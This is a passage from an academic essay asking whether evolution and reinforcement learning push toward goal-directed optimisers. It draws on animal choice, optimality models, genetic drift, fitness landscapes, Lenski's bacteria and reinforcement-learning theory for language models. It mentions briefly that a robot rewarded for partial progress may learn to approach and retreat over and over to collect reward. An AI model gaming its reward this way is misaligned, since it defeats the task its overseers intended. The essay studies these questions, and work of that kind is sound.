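Samuelson and Swinkels also show that it can be useful for a desire to depend on what is within reach. Hunting conditions change quickly, and a hunter can learn about them, so its judgement that a hunt is too dangerous is somewhat reliable. Its judgement that it can safely skip a meal is less reliable, because a famine may follow many years of plenty. Selection may therefore favour an animal that feels worse when it leaves food in front of it uneaten, but feels no such loss when it decides against a hunt. Similarly, people put cashews away before dinner because the nuts are harder to resist on the table than in the cupboard. Wanting food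 more when it is within reach makes people's choices look inconsistent, but in the model it helps them make better use of unreliable information.

This result partly supports two of the competing views. Selection produces wants, which an animal may pursue flexibly. But the less an animal understands its world, the more reason there is for it to want things other than reproductive success.

### Rules that work where they evolved

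Selection may also favour a rule that works well in the wild and badly in a laboratory. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, illustrate this with the debate over the matching law. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that animals with two ways of getting food often divide their responses in proportion to the food each has brought them:

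R₁ / (R₁ + R₂) = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of responses to each option, and F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of rewards from it. The matching law is different from probability matching, which is pulling a lever on 70 per cent of trials because it gives a reward 70 per cent of the time. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* points out that with fixed odds like these, the best policy satisfies the matching law, because an animal that always pulls the better lever also gets all its rewards from that lever.

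In other situations, an animal that matches gets less food than it could. Suppose each press of a left lever has a 1 in 9 chance of delivering a piece of food. A right lever holds at most one piece. After each press of either lever, an empty right lever has a 1 in 21 chance of loading a new piece, which stays there until the animal presses that lever. An animal that chooses between the levers at random, in proportions that obey the matching law, presses the right one 40 per cent of the time. In 90 presses, it gets an average of six pieces from the left and four from the right. If it pressed the right lever only 10 per cent of the time, it would average nine from the left and three from the right, for a total of twelve instead of ten.

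An animal could arrive at matching by shifting towards whichever lever has recently yielded more reward per press, until the two rates are equal. This rule requires little memory and no understanding of how the levers work. It may be good enough in most environments. Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, simulated a wide range of choice situations and found that matching achieved high or nearly optimal gains after a single evaluation of the options.

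Houston and colleagues note that several rules may do equally well where they evolved, in which case selection would not favour one over another. Matching in the laboratory may therefore be a side effect of whichever rule the animals happened to evolve.

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* also considers the possibility that researchers are wrong about what is optimal. It describes animals that can nest in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, where the heat kills their young when the sun shines. The sun shines with a probability of 75 per cent, so an individual gives its young the best chance by nesting in the valley. But the first rain would wipe out a population in which everyone did this. A population grows fastest when its members choose the valley only 75 per cent of the time. An observer who looked only at each individual's chances would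 count a quarter of the nests as mistakes.

Animals can also use rules that depend on patterns of change. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, emphasise that conditions usually resemble those nearby and in the recent past. They call a rule ecologically rational if it fits the statistical structure of the environment where it evolved. For example, honeybees that expect a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that have only known the weaker one. In the wild, past conditions can indicate how conditions are likely to change, so it makes sense for them to affect the response. The same response looks irrational in an experiment that removes any connection between past and future.

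Fawcett and colleagues give a similar explanation of misplaced optimism. Suppose an animal must survive for many days before it can breed, and predators are either common or rare the whole time. If they are common, the animal will almost certainly die, however careful it is. Caution makes a difference only when predators are rare, so selection adjusts the animal's level of caution to those conditions. The animal then behaves as though the danger were lower than it is on average.

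Fawcett and colleagues ask for predictions that could prove such explanations wrong because, as with Lieder and Griffiths's models, a good fit to the data is not enough. They expect some biases to be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which come in short-lived clusters, than in grazing animals with a steady food supply. Researchers have found contrast effects like the honeybees' in starlings and several mammals but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. This evidence is hard to interpret because the difference could come from the animals' ecology or from inherited physiology.

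If conditions change in a pattern that lasts for many generations, selection can build a response to the pattern into a simple rule. Planning is better suited to the case Robson's argument covers, where each generation meets odds that its ancestors could not have prepared it for.

### When the best choices are inconsistent

The inconsistent choices discussed so far were side effects or remedies for poor information. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can also violate transitivity, which means it can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that the options available now indicate which will be available soon, and that the options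 don't all take the same time to handle.

A simplified example with three foods shows how this can happen:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 30 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| C | 25 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

If the animal finds A and B together, it should eat A first, because B will still be there afterwards, but A will be gone if it starts with B. When it finds B and C, whichever it leaves will disappear, so it should take B, which has more energy and takes less time. When it finds A and C, it can again have only one, and C is worth the extra three minutes if food is scarce. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

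Suppose each pair is equally common and finding one takes twenty minutes. These choices bring in an average of 95 units of energy every 75 minutes, or 1.27 per minute. An animal that always followed the same ranking could get at most 1.18 per minute, about 7 per cent less.

In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis says the result is not an anomaly, because there are really more than three options. He is right about the example. The animal chooses "A, then B" over "B alone", rather than A over B, and it ranks such plans consistently. Fawcett and colleagues similarly note that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, which can include a choice between complete rules for how to behave.

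This affects the argument that capable agents must become coherent, because selection for performance may favour consistency between plans while producing inconsistent choices between objects. A trader could exploit these choices with a money pump only if the animal kept following its rule after the foods stopped coming and going. Robson's simple solution of giving each food one utility also fails in this example, since the value of each food depends on what else is available.

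### Reading an irrational choice in the laboratory

An animal that chooses inconsistently in an experiment may still be pursuing a goal. The experimenter may have overlooked something that matters to the animal, such as whether an option will become available again or how hungry the animal is. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses that an option's value depends on the chooser's state. If an extra option also supplies extra food, it can make the animal less hungry and so change its choices.

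But some odd choices may have no hidden benefit. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that roundworms preferred one odour to another by about two to one. When the researchers added a third odour, the preference reversed to about two to one the other way, although only about 10 per cent of the worms chose the new odour. The researchers traced such irrational behaviour to the way odours affect one another's signals within single sensory neurons. This mechanism explains how the reversal happens but gives no reason to think that the reversal helps the worm.

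Many animals choose consistently. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards of different volume or probability. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies rank females from different genetic lines consistently, and that their choices help them produce more offspring. But a fly that simply approached the strongest stimulus would also rank females consistently, so consistent choices don't prove that an animal has a goal.

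A better test is to change the conditions that supposedly make inconsistent choices useful. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals to forage for items with different chances of disappearing and returning. If an animal chooses inconsistently when the items come and go, but becomes consistent after learning that they are always available, its choices depend on their results. If it remains inconsistent after long experience with a constant set of items, it is probably following a rule that it cannot adjust within its lifetime, even if that rule helped its ancestors.

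## How close evolution comes to an optimum

A biologist who explains an organism's odd choice by the conditions in which it evolved has to assume that selection produced a good rule for those conditions. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about how safe this assumption is. If selection often falls short of the best design, it might also fail to produce organisms that pursue goals well.

### The dispute over adaptationism

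In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused other biologists of treating every feature of an organism as the solution to some problem. Their example was the spandrel, the tapering triangular space between two arches that support a dome. Any dome on round arches has such spaces, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted triangles to decorate. The human chin may similarly be a by-product of the way parts of the jaw grow. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists usually invent another and seldom consider chance, growth or history.

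Few biologists defended the extreme position that evolution makes organisms optimal. Dawkins was often accused of holding it. He doubted at first that anyone did, but then found that Lewontin himself had written in 1967 that it is virtually impossible to do a better job than an organism does in its own environment.

John Maynard Smith published the most influential defence of optimality models in 1978. To build such a model, a biologist specifies which options are open to the animal, what selection maximises, and how the trait is inherited, and then calculates the best option. If the animal does something else, the biologist concludes that one of these assumptions is wrong. According to Maynard Smith, testing the model tests "the specific hypotheses about constraints, optimization criteria, and heredity", not whether nature optimises. He and Geoffrey Parker argued the same in a 1990 review.

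This answers the charge of blind faith, but as with resource-rational models, a good fit after several revisions is weak evidence of how close evolution comes to an optimum. A model that correctly predicts a number from independent measurements is better evidence, because a poorly optimised animal would probably not match the prediction.

### Models that predict behaviour

Some of the best predictions concern sex ratios. Every child has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, and parents who tend to have sons gain more grandchildren. Ronald Fisher concluded in 1930 that selection favours parents who divide resources equally between sons and daughters. His argument holds even where a few males mate with many females and most males never breed. Dawkins notes that this is wasteful for the population, but no mutant parent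 could do better by dividing resources differently.

William Hamilton worked out in 1967 what happens when brothers compete for mates. Suppose n female wasps lay their eggs in the same fly pupa, and the offspring mate there before the daughters fly away. In the simplest version of his model, the best proportion of sons is

r* = (n − 1) / (2n)

The predicted share of sons is 25 per cent when two mothers lay together, 45 per cent for ten, and nearly Fisher's half for a large number. A lone mother should have just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* can control the ratio because its fertilised eggs become daughters and its unfertilised eggs become sons. Roughly one in ten of a lone female's eggs is a son. In 1980 John Werren reported that when a second female lays on the same pupa, her share of sons is larger the fewer eggs she adds, much as the theory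 predicts.

Foraging models have had similar successes. Crows on the coast of British Columbia break whelks by dropping them on rocks. Reto Zach dropped whelks from various heights and found that drops from about five metres required the least total climbing per broken shell. Lower drops needed too many repeats, and higher ones wasted effort. The crows' average was 5.2 metres. Parker reasoned similarly about male dung flies, which fertilise more eggs the longer they mate but then have less time to find other females. He predicted matings of 41 minutes and observed about 36.

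Other predictions were only roughly right. A standard model of diet implies that a bird should ignore small prey completely once large prey are common enough. When John Krebs and colleagues moved pieces of mealworm past great tits on a conveyor belt in 1977, the birds became choosier at about the point the model predicted but kept taking some of the small pieces.

Biologists tend to build such models for measurable behaviour that strongly affects reproduction, so these successes are not a representative sample of all traits. They do show that selection can bring some behaviour within a few per cent of a calculated optimum.

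### Six constraints on perfection

Dawkins accepted much of the criticism and listed six reasons why animals fall short of an optimum. The first is that an animal may be adapted to past conditions, like the moth at the lamp. Gannets normally lay one egg, yet a pair can rear two chicks if an experimenter adds a second egg. The ornithologist David Lack suggested that laying a single egg evolved when food was scarcer.

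History also constrains evolution, because it has to modify what already exists, and every intermediate stage has to work. In mammals, a nerve to the larynx runs down into the chest, passes behind the aorta and comes back up, which is a very long detour in a giraffe. Each small increase in neck length made the detour only slightly more of a disadvantage, whereas rerouting the nerve would have disrupted the embryo's development.

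Selection also needs genetic variation to act on. Cattle breeders have selected successfully for milk yield, size, hornlessness and fierceness. Dairy farmers would profit from cows that bore mostly heifers, but all attempts to breed them had failed when Dawkins wrote, apparently because the variation was missing. Fisher's theory explains why an equal sex ratio is stable, but without that variation the ratio in cattle might stay equal even if selection favoured a different one.

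The fourth constraint is that every improvement has drawbacks. Dawkins and Jane Brockmann studied digger wasps, which stock burrows with paralysed katydids (a kind of bush cricket) as food for their young. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow and eventually fight over it. Each fights for a time proportional to the number of katydids she brought, although the winner gets them all. This behaviour may be close to the best available if a wasp can register her own efforts but cannot count the contents of the burrow, even though it looks like the mistake of valuing something by the effort already put into it. A related species does inspect its burrows, but only once each morning, which suggests that inspection has drawbacks.

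Selection also falls short of an optimum for individual bodies because a gene can persist through its average effect, even if it harms some of the bodies that carry it. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. If people without the gene lose 10 per cent of their fitness to malaria, and people with two copies lose 90 per cent to the disease, selection holds the gene at a frequency of 10 per cent, and 1 per cent of children are born with two copies.

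Finally, environments are unpredictable and sometimes hostile. A monkey may have a sound rule for judging which branches will bear its weight and still die because it mistakes a camouflaged python for a branch.

Dawkins proposed the word "meliorizing", from the Latin for "better", for the way selection favours the best of the variants that exist at the time. He rejected "satisficing" as a description of evolution because an organism that is merely good enough will lose to a better rival. An animal may still satisfice in Simon's sense when it chooses a nest or a mate.

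### The limit set by chance

Even a useful gene variant may disappear because its few carriers die in a storm. Such accidents randomly change the frequency of every gene variant from one generation to the next, which biologists call genetic drift. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as much as the real one, and it is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals.

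Suppose each copy of a new mutation gives its carrier an advantage s. In the simplest case, where the real and effective sizes are equal and every individual carries two copies of each gene, Motoo Kimura's formula for the chance that the mutation eventually spreads to everyone is

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s))

If s is far below about 1/(2Ne), the mutation spreads mainly by chance. An advantage of one in a million has very different prospects in two populations:

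| Effective size | 1/(2Ne) | Chance with no advantage | Chance with s = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| 100 million | 0.000000005 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The advantage makes the mutation 2 per cent more likely to spread than a neutral one in the smaller population, and 400 times as likely in the larger one. An equally harmful mutation is about 2 per cent less likely to spread than a neutral one in the smaller population and has practically no chance in the larger one. The long-term effective population of humans is commonly estimated at ten thousand, while many microbes have effective populations in the millions or more.

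The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis applies this to whole traits. Selection refines a trait until the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1/(2Ne), and drift then prevents further progress. Lynch's main evidence is that species with larger effective populations tend to copy their DNA more accurately. Humans acquire about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ new mutations per nucleotide per generation, compared with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the bacterium *E. coli*. The comparison is imperfect because a human generation involves many cell divisions and the species differ in many ways besides population size.

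Drift mainly hinders fine adjustment. An advantage of 1 per cent is 200 times the threshold for a population of 10,000. Most new mutants die out while they are rare, so even a mutation with this advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading each time it appears. Once it is common, though, selection will reliably favour it. If better planning often saved lives, drift alone would not have stopped it from evolving in our ancestors, though drift could have stopped selection from removing small flaws in their planning.

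### How long the search takes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a fitness landscape. Each genotype is a point whose height is its fitness, and its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, a population climbs from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches a local optimum, a peak where every neighbour is less fit.

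Landscapes can have many peaks because the effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the genotype. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, describe a well-known test with five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together greatly increase antibiotic resistance. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them.

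Wright took it for granted that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak. Kaznatcheev, in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), proved that this need not be so. In one of his examples, the genotype has six positions with two variants each, and the only peak is two uphill steps from the start. A population that always moves to its fittest neighbour nevertheless takes a winding route of 14 steps, because the shortcut begins with a smaller gain. In the general version with 2n positions, the route has

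2^(n+1) − 2

steps. With 120 positions, this is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At one step per second, the climb would take about five times the present age of the universe. An earlier paper, Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), shows that populations that move to a random fitter neighbour can also take impractically long, even where a short uphill path exists from every genotype.

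If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no procedure can quickly find even a local peak on every landscape with many peaks, however it moves the population. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) notes that this applies even if genes interact only in pairs.

These results concern the worst case, and Kaznatcheev leaves open how common hard landscapes are in nature. He cites measurements of 981 single mutations in one yeast gene. None improved on the normal version, so that gene seems to be at a peak already. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about natural evolution from his proofs, because nobody knows whether such landscapes exist and the models greatly simplify how populations evolve.

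Some large measured fitness landscapes are easier to climb than their many peaks would suggest. For one metabolic enzyme, essentially the same very large set of genotypes has uphill paths to all the high peaks. But a population with an uphill path to a peak won't necessarily reach it. Srivastava and colleagues report that if fitness is assigned at random to long DNA sequences, the average peak can be reached uphill from about 53 per cent of all genotypes. Most genotypes must therefore have uphill paths to many different peaks, and a population can end up on only one of them.

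*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) considers how long a population takes to find a gene with a new function when all sequences without that function are equally fit, so selection cannot guide the search. The target includes every sequence that differs from an ideal one at no more than a certain fraction of its positions. Because DNA has four letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal at about three quarters of its positions. If the target allows differences only at a smaller fraction than that, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

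When a genetic sequence differs from the ideal at half its positions, a random mutation hits a wrong letter half the time and corrects it in one case out of three, so the chance of moving closer is 1/6. The other half of the time, it hits a correct letter and spoils it. The sequence is therefore three times as likely to move away from the ideal as towards it, even if it started close to the ideal. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that running many independent searches that start far from the ideal doesn't solve the problem. Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, saves too little time to matter.

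Their solution is for evolution to start near the target again and again. Duplication of an existing gene might repeatedly supply copies that are two mutations away from a new function. For a gene of 1,000 letters, the chance that the next two mutations are both right is

(2/3,000) × (1/3,000) ≈ 1 in 4.5 million

Most copies will drift away, but a few million attempts give a good chance of success. If evolution usually finds new functions this way, it depends heavily on what organisms already have. That would fit Papineau's suggestion that means-end reasoning was added to an older system of drives and habits.

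### Selection without foresight

Selection can also move a population away from a better solution it already has. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, showed this with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation. After about 15,000 generations, populations with a rate of about 4.6 were the fittest.

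The researchers then let the mutation rate evolve. It ended far below the best rate of 4.6 whether it started at 0.001 or at 10. Populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. On a logarithmic scale, their final fitness averaged 4.6, compared with 1.2 for populations that started at 0.001 and 14.5 for populations held at the best rate.

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage benefits immediately from mutating less, while the benefit of mutating more may take a long time to appear. When Clune and colleagues put organisms with the best long-term mutation rate in competition with organisms that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. Near-optimal rates did evolve in a simpler world with no valleys between fitness peaks, where useful mutations came quickly, but much lower rates evolved when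 the valleys were wide.

On Lynch's hypothesis, too, selection generally pushes mutation rates down until genetic drift stops it. The experiments with digital organisms suggest that the lowest rate selection can reach may be bad for the lineage in the long run. The optimal rate therefore depends on the time scale, and selection favours the rate that is better in the short term.

### Bacteria after tens of thousands of generations

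The longest direct test of whether evolution reaches a peak began on 24 February 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Each day, researchers move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers regularly freeze samples, so they can thaw the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants.

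They measure relative fitness as the ratio of the two growth exponents:

W = ln(growth of descendants) / ln(growth of ancestors)

If the ancestors double 5 times while the descendants double 8.5 times, W is 1.7, which is about the value after 50,000 generations.

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two descriptions of this rise in 2013. In the first, fitness approaches a ceiling of 1 + m, and in the second it has no ceiling:

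W = 1 + m·t / (t + h)

W = (1 + b·t)^a

In both formulas, t is the number of generations and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The second formula, a power law, fitted significantly better. Under it, fitness rises more and more slowly but never stops rising. With round values close to the fitted ones, a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, it gives a fitness of 1.48 after 10,000 generations, 1.59 after 20,000, 1.74 after 50,000 and only 2.19 after 500,000.

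The power law also predicted data that were not used to fit it. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015) extended the measurements by 10,000 generations, and the power law again did better than the model with a ceiling. By 2019 the populations had passed 70,000 generations, according to *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap*.

In the most recent check, Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competition data using both the usual measure of fitness, the ratio of the competitors' growth exponents over a daily cycle, and the difference between those exponents. In one of their simulations, the difference levelled off while the ratio kept rising. For Lenski's bacteria, both measures gave the same long-term trend, so the continuing rise is not an artefact of using the ratio. However, they ranked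 the twelve populations differently at almost every time point, so any claim about which population is fittest depends on the measure.

A genome of limited length has a finite number of variants, so some maximum must exist, and the power law cannot hold forever. But after tens of thousands of generations in constant and very simple conditions, the bacteria in the experiment are still not detectably close to that maximum. Kaznatcheev suggests that they may be on a hard landscape, where the advantages of nearby mutants have to decline slowly. Wiser and colleagues, however, derived a power law from two more ordinary causes. Useful mutations in different bacteria compete with one another, and each tends to add less as fitness rises. So the slowing gains fit a hard landscape but could also occur without one.

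Even if a population stopped evolving completely, that would not prove it had reached a peak. In the model in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021), populations spend most of their time waiting for the next useful mutation. Suppose a population of a million has one such mutation available, with a chance of one in 100 billion per individual per generation. The mutation will appear about once in 100,000 generations. If it gives an advantage of 1 per cent and isn't lost by chance while still rare, it will spread through the population in roughly 1,400 generations. An observer would therefore see a stable species almost all the time, even though a single mutation could make it fitter.

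### What imperfect adaptation implies about goals

An organism's distance from the fitness optimum is poor evidence of whether it has goals. A giraffe persistently looks for leaves despite its badly routed nerve, while a *Nasonia* female may come close to the best sex ratio by responding to a few cues, without representing her grandchildren or anything else as a goal. The distance is better evidence of how completely an organism can pursue any goals it has, because the limits that keep it from the optimum also apply to the eyes, memory and reasoning it uses to pursue them.

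These findings also weaken Lieder and Griffiths's assumption that evolution and learning have supplied roughly the best heuristics for everyday decisions. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that this assumption makes decisions easy for the mind only by making evolution's search extremely hard. It presents proofs that no efficient procedure can reliably complete that search, whether for well-adapted heuristics or specialised mental modules. Selecting for a general ability to solve problems is easier for evolution, but it leaves the hard computation to the mind.

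This somewhat supports Hubinger and colleagues' case for a general planner over a large collection of perfected rules, but again not over a few crude rules. As with the fitness landscapes, the proofs concern reliable success on every version of a problem, whereas evolution only has to succeed on the versions that organisms meet.

Whether selection tends to reach goal-directed designs depends on whether the intermediate steps are useful. If small improvements in memory, foresight and the flexibility of drives each raised fitness, selection could have built a planner gradually. But if planning was useless until several parts were in place, a lineage might have kept relying on habits for a very long time. To find out, biologists would need to compare related animals that differ in how far ahead they can plan, because the sex ratios of wasps and the growth of *E. coli* can't settle the question.

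## How close reinforcement learning comes to an optimum

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the best possible policy, given enough time. But the proofs rest on strong assumptions, and the time needed can be as long as the climbs on Kaznatcheev's hardest fitness landscapes.

### What the theorems guarantee

The oldest guarantees cover tabular problems, in which the learner keeps a separate entry for every action in every situation. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that one such method, Q-learning, converges to the true long-run value of each action if it tries every action in every situation infinitely often and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. A learner that then always picks the action with the highest value behaves optimally. The robot whose thirty junctions allow a billion layouts could hardly try every action in every layout even once. A neural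 network avoids the table by sharing parameters between situations, but an update that helps in one situation can then harm performance in another, and the proof no longer applies.

Policy gradient methods such as Williams's have a guarantee of their own. It concerns softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. For tabular problems, researchers have shown that such a policy eventually comes close to the optimum if it follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that the number of updates can reach

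(1/η) × |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c is a positive constant. The discount factor γ reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. If c were 0.3, a learner with 100 states and a step size of 1 would need 10¹⁶ updates when looking ten steps ahead, and 10¹²⁸ when looking twenty steps ahead. Li and colleagues assume an exact gradient and a reasonable starting policy, so neither noise nor a bad start explains the slow learning. Their result describes a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

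### Why rare success stalls learning

A policy with one parameter is enough to illustrate one cause of slow learning. Suppose the robot finds its charger with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and receives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each success pushes θ up in proportion to 1 − p, and successes make up a fraction p of all attempts, so the expected gradient is

p(1 − p)

The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the robot's chance of success. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about one millionth at p = 0.000001. At the lower chance, the robot needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward, and at a learning rate of 0.1, that reward raises its chance to only 1.1 in a million. If every update equalled the average, the robot would need about 130 updates to reach a 50 per cent chance from 10 per cent, about 1,100 from 1 per cent, and about 10 million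 from one in a million.

Long tasks easily produce such odds. If a robot must pass twenty junctions, each with one dead end and one path onward, and chooses at random, it reaches the charger about once in a million runs. Engineers can encourage exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently look best, by adding randomness or rewarding visits to unfamiliar places. They can also start the robot near the charger and move it further away as it improves. Rewarding partial progress is riskier, because a robot rewarded for each approach may learn to approach and retreat repeatedly.

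The stall is a serious problem for the view that optimisation pressure favours goal-directed systems. If a network almost never does anything like a search, training has almost no successful searches to reinforce, no matter how much reward searching would eventually earn. The same problem arises in evolution when a planner is useless until several of its parts are in place.

Language models start from a better position because they have already learned from human text, but the problem returns on hard questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage, which takes the place of the raw reward in the update:

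A = (r − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of group's rewards)

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer in a model's group of answers to a question is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success will get all 16 answers in a group wrong 85 per cent of the time. If exactly one answer is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success gets a large weight in training.

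Training on easier problems can help a model solve a harder one sooner. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. For example, a model that gets each of twenty steps right 70 per cent of the time will complete the whole chain about once in 1,250 attempts. If training on problems it can solve raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it will complete the chain 36 per cent of the time.

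### Losing the ability to explore

When training reinforces a success, it also makes the model less likely to try anything else. Researchers measure the remaining randomness by the policy's entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Researchers average the entropy over the tokens the model writes. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If one of the two has a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy is 0.06.

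Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 73 per cent of the loss of entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy on test problems, R, closely followed the curve

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.8, accuracy would rise from 40 to 60 per cent as entropy fell from 0.69 to zero, and would then stop. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the accuracy of one family of models 200 steps later. Their typical error was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

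Entropy falls when training strengthens tokens that were already likely, and rises when it strengthens rare ones. Models tend to be right when they are confident, so entropy usually falls. Cui and colleagues therefore restrained updates for the tokens where high probability and high advantage most strongly coincide. Their results page, verl's *Recipe* (2025), reports that one version of this method raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. So the ceiling depends on the training procedure, and Cui and colleagues do not consider it intrinsic to reinforcement learning.

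A model can improve without giving up randomness, contrary to what the curve suggests. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a bonus for randomness whenever a model's entropy fell below its starting level. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found better test results with a larger bonus for randomness.

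But randomness is not useful in itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, describes one run that maintained its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied productive sharpening. It also found that one of Cui and colleagues' methods slows entropy collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

A network may also lose its ability to learn, even if it still encounters new situations. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. They called this decline "loss of plasticity" and largely prevented it by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values.

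### Ceilings on performance

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying how performance rises with the amount of computation, C. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers on problems held back from training, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. M is the amount of computation that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, three times M gives 90 per cent of the possible gain and ten times M gives 99 per cent. Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first half of a 100,000 processor-hour run, and the second half closely followed the prediction.

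The ceiling differed between methods. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the final method suggested an error margin of only 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The lower ceiling therefore cannot be the optimum for the task. Longer answers and larger batches of questions also raised the ceiling, although they slowed early progress. A larger model passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the training computation. But when Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings, so the benefits of these changes overlap.

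Early curves also make it hard to tell whether there is a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the saturating curve with one that rises by the same amount each time computation doubles. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two runs almost equally well. By step 350, the model training only on mathematics had stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the one training on mathematics and programming had levelled off. The same problem arises with Lenski's bacteria, though the evidence there more clearly favours the curve without a ceiling.

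### Whether training adds abilities

Some of these limits might come from the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

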